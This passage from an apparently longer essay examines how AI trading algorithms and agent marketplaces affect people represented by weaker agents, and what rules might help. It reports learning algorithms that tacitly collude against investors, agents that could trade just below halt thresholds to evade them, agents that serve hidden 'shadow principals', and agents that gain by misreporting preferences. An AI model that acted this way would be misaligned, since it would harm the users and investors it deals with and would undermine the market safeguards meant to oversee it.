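Smaller price steps are another rule whose effect depends on who is trading. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026) describes simulations by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which smaller steps sometimes widened the spread, even though they should help investors by making it easier for market makers to undercut each other. The simulated market makers were algorithms that learned by trial and error. With more possible prices to try, they tested each one less often and took longer to learn that undercutting was profitable.

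### A better rule that made a weak agent more costly

Chen and colleagues also varied how the market paid for information. A monitor searched for evidence about each contract and posted what it found. If paid for every report, it could profit by posting the same fact again in different words. Paying only for new evidence cut the number of wrongly settled contracts from 2.22 to 0.80 per world in the version with simple programs.

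With Claude agents, the better payment rule, which paid the monitor only for new evidence, widened the gap between principals represented by Sonnet and those represented by Haiku. Under that rule, Sonnet's principals made 12.5 more per episode, plus or minus 2.6, and did better in all six worlds. When the monitor earned money for every report, they made 2.9 more, plus or minus 3.9, so there may have been no difference.

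Chen and colleagues don't know why the gap shrank when the monitor posted repeated reports. A stronger model might be expected to ignore repeats better, which would widen the gap, but the repeats barely changed the accuracy of either model's forecasts. Chen and colleagues also suggest that few principals would notice a gap of 12.5, as in Project Deal, because it was only two-thirds of the standard deviation of individual profits.

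### Learning traders that hold back

Better-informed traders can also raise their profits by competing less with one another. Suppose two firms know that a share trading at $100 is worth $106, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 200, the price is $104 and each makes $400. If each buys only 150, the price is $103 and each makes $450, so the people selling to them lose $900 instead of $800. Either firm could cheat by buying 225 shares, which would raise its profit to about $506 and cut the other's to about $338. A cartel therefore normally needs some way to punish cheating.

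In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading algorithms can learn to hold back like this without communicating. Each algorithm learned by trial and error which purchases were most profitable, knowing nothing about its rival. Where prices closely reflected how much others had traded, the algorithms bought cautiously but switched to aggressive trading after a suspiciously large price movement. This switch punished cheating, and profits were about 10 per cent higher than under ordinary competition.

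In noisier markets the algorithms avoided aggressive trades for a less sophisticated reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". After an aggressive trade happened to lose a lot of money, an algorithm rated that kind of trade poorly and rarely tried it again, so it never got the results that would have shown the loss was bad luck. If all the algorithms have this bias, they all earn more.

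In the first kind of market, two algorithms made about 54 each per round, and investors who trade without following news about an asset's value lost about 108 between them. Dou and colleagues give the examples of individuals who trade on price patterns and pension funds that buy short-term protection against losses. These investors would have lost most of that money without collusion, because the algorithms were better informed. Collusion raised the algorithms' profits by 10 per cent, which implies that it accounted for only about 10 of the 108. In a noisier market, the same group lost 88, and people who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, lost 20.

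The market makers broke even in those simulations, but they can also overcharge investors. HEC Paris describes work in which learning market makers sometimes quoted prices almost twice the competitive level. They raised prices quickly when their profits came under pressure and lowered them slowly afterwards. Adding more market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested whether trading algorithms that learn by trial and error punish a rival for cheating. The algorithms held back their trading almost as much as a cartel would and gained nearly half of a cartel's extra profit. But when Tran and Yu copied the running market and forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a single round, its rival never reacted and the cheating was profitable. Their market had no investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues had also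 found learning errors rather than punishment in markets with few such investors. Language models may behave differently from these algorithms. GPT-5.5, which received instructions but no training in the market, traded at about the competitive level. In a separate pricing game, only one of nine untrained language models punished a rival for cutting its price.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents approached the competitive price less well than markets of people. Poor prices in such markets may therefore have nothing to do with collusion, and regulators wouldn't help by splitting up a cartel if the agents were simply trading badly.

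### Missing buyers, adaptive rivals and clients who leave

The crash results depend heavily on buyers that Wang and Saxena had to invent. When they doubled the number of value traders, 200 agents no longer crashed the market. In a real crash, buyers might withdraw, as they did in 2010, and the price would fall further. Or firms might learn to expect the agents' mistakes and keep money ready to buy. That would make the crashes smaller, but the agents' clients would still lose money to those firms.

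Simulated agents also don't respond as their makers would. Wang and Saxena partly tested whether this matters by letting Luna make live decisions while the price fell, and the market crashed about as often as before. But no company in the simulation changed its agent's instructions after the first crash. The trial-and-error traders do adapt, but they needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round a second, that would take between eight months and about 1,600 years, during which a real market would change many times. However, Dou and colleagues point out that firms can train algorithms in simulated markets first.

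In *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated trading venue sent more customers to the market makers with the narrowest spreads, and announced beforehand how strongly it would do so. The market makers then retrained under this rule. A test that kept their behaviour fixed would have measured only the rule's immediate effect. Applying the rule most strongly in calm periods, instead of at random times, cut customers' costs in those periods by 0.04 ticks in the main experiment. But costs rose in volatile periods, so the timing was worthwhile only if calm periods counted at least 1.38 times as much as volatile ones.

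Wu and colleagues held the total amount of customer trading fixed, and the uninformed investors in Dou and colleagues' simulations keep trading however much they lose. Real clients can change brokers, trade less or stop using AI agents, so a trader that overcharges them may earn less than in the simulations. This discourages overcharging only if clients notice their losses, and clients who leave may miss trades that would have benefited them.

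## Arguments for and against carrying the lessons over to AI agents

Several groups of researchers use stock markets to predict what will happen to people represented by AI agents, even though an agent that books rooms, disputes bills and haggles over furniture may never trade a share. Others expect cheap agents to help the people who bargain worst today.

### Who compares AI agents with trading algorithms

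Tomašev and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who coined the term "high-frequency negotiation", suggest that a better agent could be a bigger advantage than any comparable one in today's markets, because agents can bargain far more often than people. But more frequent bargaining adds to that advantage only if it covers more of a person's spending. Suppose a household spends $30,000 a year, and its weaker agent costs it 2 per cent of every negotiated price. The household loses $100 if it negotiates only for a $5,000 used car, and $600 if agents negotiate the price of everything it buys.

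They also warn of flash crashes. If agents trade in a market closely linked to the ordinary economy, a collapse in that market could damage other parts of the economy before anyone reacts. One of their suggestions is to give agents a separate currency, which would partly insulate other markets.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) ask in *Agentic Inequality* whether a person can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many she can run at once. Studies of trading mostly measure quality, especially speed, but the number of agents can matter too. Suppose quotes for a repair are spread evenly between $80 and $120. Someone whose single agent has time to ask one firm pays $100 on average. With three agents each asking a different firm, the lowest quote averages $90. With nine it averages $84, and with 39 it averages $81, so most of the benefit comes from the first few agents.

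Sharp and colleagues also argue that agents are delegates, whereas earlier technologies were tools. Someone with a slow computer could still negotiate well by telephone, but if two agents settle the price, her own bargaining skill no longer affects it.

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, focus more on the marketplace. Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, concerns the systems themselves. They argue that even a well-trained agent may learn to race, stall or manipulate the queue if the market's rules reward it. Their main example is the speed race in continuous order books, but they don't test their argument with an experiment.

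The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it looks. *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Agentic Inequality* share an author, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, and both cite the same experiment, by Zhu and colleagues, to show that stronger agents get better deals.

### People who have no agent today

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most hopeful account. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote it in a personal capacity. The essay starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Krier expects agents to do for pennies what now costs $10,000 in legal fees, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

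Agents could also bargain as a group. In one of Krier's examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price. If the factory would pay up to $1 million, each resident has at most $100 at stake, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer but enough to justify having an agent join. A coalition also makes the quality of each member's own agent less important, just as savers in a fund don't have to choose a trading algorithm. But sellers' agents could also form coalitions and agree on prices, as cartels do.

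In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) likewise expect agents to offer ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mostly to the wealthy.

This hope is compatible with the warnings about inequality, because the two use different baselines. Suppose a tenant and her landlord have $1,000 to divide when they renew a lease. Bargaining for herself, she would get $200. A basic agent would get her $350, and an excellent one $500. With the basic agent, she gets $150 less than with the excellent one but $150 more than on her own. If the landlord then buys a better agent and her share falls to $100, she is worse off than when neither of them had an agent. Project Deal can't show which outcome is more likely, because it compared models with each other and not with people haggling for themselves.

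### The analogy as an argument

The case for carrying the lessons over depends on four premises:

1. People will deal with each other through agents of unequal ability, as investors already do.
2. What the agents trade is similar enough to shares for the losses to take a similar form.
3. A better agent wins for the same reasons in both settings.
4. Competition will limit clients' losses, as it does for small investors in shares.
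5. Therefore, rules that have reduced investors' losses will also help people with weaker AI agents.

The premise that agents will be unequal seems safe, though the other premises are less secure. Sharp and colleagues note that companies already charge more for models that reason better or respond faster. The cost of running a given model is falling, but an agent also needs access to databases and other companies' software, and their owners can keep charging for it.

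### Identical shares and one-off bargains

Unlike used bicycles, shares in a company are interchangeable and have a public price. Aldridge therefore compares agents' negotiations with dealer markets, where a customer bargains with one dealer at a time. Most corporate and municipal bonds trade this way.

The evidence from bonds is less comforting than that from shares. Aldridge cites a 2007 study by Green and colleagues, which found that dealers in US municipal bonds earned substantial markups, with much larger ones on small trades. Individuals therefore paid the most. Unlike a wholesaler in shares, a bond dealer who recognises an inexperienced customer has no public quote to beat.

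The bond market can offer better lessons about private bargains than the stock exchange. Even bonds are easier to compare than bicycles, since the same bond may trade again next week. The losses from a weak agent are therefore likely closer to those in Project Deal than to the tiny cost of speed races in London.

Some purchases by agents won't involve haggling. Under x402, a payment standard launched by the crypto company Coinbase, a seller's computer sends a price and the agent either pays or leaves. A weak agent can't get a worse price by bargaining badly, though the seller could quote different prices to different customers. Fixed prices also prevent some worthwhile deals. If a report costs $3 to supply and is worth $8 to a buyer but is priced at $10, the buyer won't purchase it and the $5 of possible benefit is lost.

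### Arriving first and bargaining well

An exchange gives the shares to whoever's order arrives first, but a shopper whose agent reveals her budget loses money because the seller learns how much she can spend. Delaying both sides' messages by a second or an hour wouldn't help her.

Still, marketplaces for agents can reward speed. Bansal and colleagues found that customers' agents favoured the first offer to arrive. Scarce goods could also set off races. Aldridge observes that agents have open standards for using tools, making payments and proving their identity, but none for deciding who gets something that several of them want. If a designer chose "first come, first served" because it is easy to program, agents would race to book hotel rooms as trading firms race to trade stocks.

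Inverso and colleagues distinguish between what a market's rules can guarantee and what depends on how agents respond to them. For example, a booking site can guarantee that the highest bidder gets the room, but not that an agent knows what the room is worth to its user.

Good rules can make up for some lack of skill, as Gode and Sunder showed with programs that bid at random. Aldridge points out that their result assumes the traders make independent errors. A thousand agents built on the same model might all overpay for the same reason.

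### Whether savings reach clients

Krier expects competition between providers to make agents loyal, because users who can switch easily will abandon an agent that works against them. But users have to notice the problem first, and those with the weaker model in Project Deal apparently didn't.

An agent may also serve someone other than its user. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may reflect. A broker that sends orders wherever it earns the largest rebate has a similar conflict of interest.

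Sellers also have to compete. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make it easier to search and draw up contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. If every tenant's agent applies for 200 flats instead of five, each landlord receives 40 times as many applications and learns less from each one. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare as an open question. A public quote also protects small investors in shares, but most negotiations between agents will lack one.

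The analogy with automated trading is therefore strongest for scarce, standard goods on a busy platform, such as hotel rooms, concert tickets or computing time, and weakest for private bargains over unusual things, where losses are probably larger. The conclusion about rules has to be tested separately for each rule.

### Batches

A marketplace could allocate scarce goods such as hotel rooms in batches, which Inverso and colleagues discuss as a response to speed races.

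A single buyer's agent can also collect several offers before choosing. Aldridge describes bond investors doing this by sending a request to several dealers at once, but the method has limits in dealer markets. Investors in one type of credit derivative typically contacted only a few dealers. When a request goes to many dealers, the winner worries about having misjudged the price, and more dealers learn what the customer wants.

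Batches work best when bids differ only in price. For other cases, Aldridge proposes that each agent report how much its user cares about each product feature, and that the marketplace then match users with products. In simulations of 100 small markets, the share of agents that did worse than their average under random allocation fell from 50 to 16 per cent.

Batching would remove the advantage of arriving first, but it can still reward an agent for misreporting its user's preferences. In a separate test with ten shoppers and ten pairs of headphones, the matching achieved 99 per cent of the highest possible total benefit but left one shopper worse off than a random allocation would on average. Her agent could have gained 33.6 points by misreporting her preferences, compared with an average benefit of about 147 points per shopper.

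No large marketplace for shopping agents appears to have adopted batches by December 2026.

### Delays and charges for messages

An equal delay for all agents would do little in a negotiation, but a pause that lets the user check a decision could help more. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard from September that records the terms an agent agreed to and holds riskier choices until a person approves them. According to the article, someone who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes.

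Such pauses become impractical when an agent makes hundreds of decisions a day. A seller could also set its best offer to expire before the user looks at her phone.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest very small taxes on messages between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions. These would discourage an agent from sending repeated offers to find out the worst terms its opponent will accept. At one cent a message, a company that sent 50 such offers to each of 10,000 shoppers' agents would pay $5,000.

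However, the tax would also fall on comparison shopping. A shopper whose agent sent four messages to each of 100 sellers would pay $4, which is a lot for a $20 purchase. Canada's message fee had a similar side effect, widening spreads. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such taxes have risks and drawbacks.

### Price limits and halts

A price band needs a reference price. For a new laptop, a marketplace could average the prices of recent sales of the same model and refuse any sale more than 20 per cent above that average. It couldn't do this for a one-off item, so the user would have to set her own limit, and her agent could still overpay within it.

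Halts would be most useful where agents can resell what they buy, such as computing time or tickets, because a fall in price can then trigger more sales. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes responding in stages, from raising charges or limiting messages for particular agents to pausing all nonessential activity. A sudden increase in transactions or one group of agents taking over a resource could trigger a halt.

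Agents might learn to avoid these triggers. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) warns that they could trade just below the threshold for a halt or exploit predictable price movements after one. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep some thresholds secret.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Inverso and colleagues want a market's rules to be explicit so that researchers can work out in advance what behaviour the rules allow. Bidders in a crash need to know which trades will stand, as stock exchanges recognised after 2010. A marketplace could publish its rules for cancelling deals and hide only the signals that make it investigate an agent.

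### A duty of loyalty

In June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner was preparing a bill to regulate AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. The European Commission presented a proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

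The easiest part of such a duty to enforce would be a ban on taking money from the other side, because regulators could check payments without judging how well an agent bargained. A perfectly loyal agent can still negotiate poorly, but it would be much harder to apply anything like best execution to a one-off bargain, which has no market price for comparison.

When one company supplies both the buyer's and the seller's agents, it can't fulfill any duties it has to both people by getting each the best possible price, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. It could instead promise not to share their private information and to give both the same quality of agent.

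Sharp and colleagues add that the law usually focuses on a single, clearly defined wrong, while a weak agent may do harm through many small disadvantages. Someone who loses $2.50 on each of 200 deals has lost $500, but no single loss is worth a legal claim.

### Published results

Aldridge reports that trading costs for corporate bonds fell when a US system called TRACE began publishing the prices of completed trades. Marketplaces for agents could follow this precedent and publish the prices of completed deals for standard goods. For one-off bargains, published prices would be a weaker guide to an agent's skill and might expose more of people's private business.

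Testing the agents may work better. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and paid agents on standard tasks and in controlled contests with each other. Suppose a better model gains $2.50 more per deal, and the results of individual deals typically vary by $15 in either direction. With 900 test bargains for each model, the comparison would have a random error of about 70 cents, small enough to detect the difference. A regulator or consumer group could run this many tests, though no user could do so alone.

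The results would go out of date quickly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents strongly favoured products in certain positions on a page, and that these positions differed between models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A report on the preview would have misled users of the official version. Companies could also train agents to do well on the published tests, so testers would need to keep changing the tasks. No regulator appears to have required such reports by late 2026.

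### Equal access

Equal access could mean that everyone has a decent agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which every citizen would be entitled to a useful agent, and ask whether governments should provide the agents or subsidise private ones. Krier suggests vouchers and a "right to an agent", like the right to a public defender. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single government-backed provider could weaken competition, and that capping the power of the best agents could hold back innovation.

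Evidence from the stock market gives only limited support for these proposals. Wider access to microwave data helped investors who never bought it themselves, but in a private negotiation each person needs a good agent of her own. A public agent as capable as last year's best would protect her from basic mistakes, but a company could still use this year's best agent to bargain against her.

*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources. The aim, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is an outcome in which nobody would prefer what another person received. Users would have equal budgets, but the paper acknowledges that more capable agents might still bid more effectively.

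Agents also need access to the places where people shop. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Agents would have to identify themselves, platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and any restriction would have to address a specific harm and go no further than necessary. A website could still block an agent that overloaded its computers.

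US practice fell short of this in 2026. Pattison and colleagues write that existing laws and terms of service give platforms almost unlimited freedom to block agents. A court granted a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, and Pattison and colleagues see a standard emerging under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. In November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that some retailers accepted shopping agents while others, including Amazon, blocked them. A shopper can't use even a very good agent to compare prices at a shop that blocks it.
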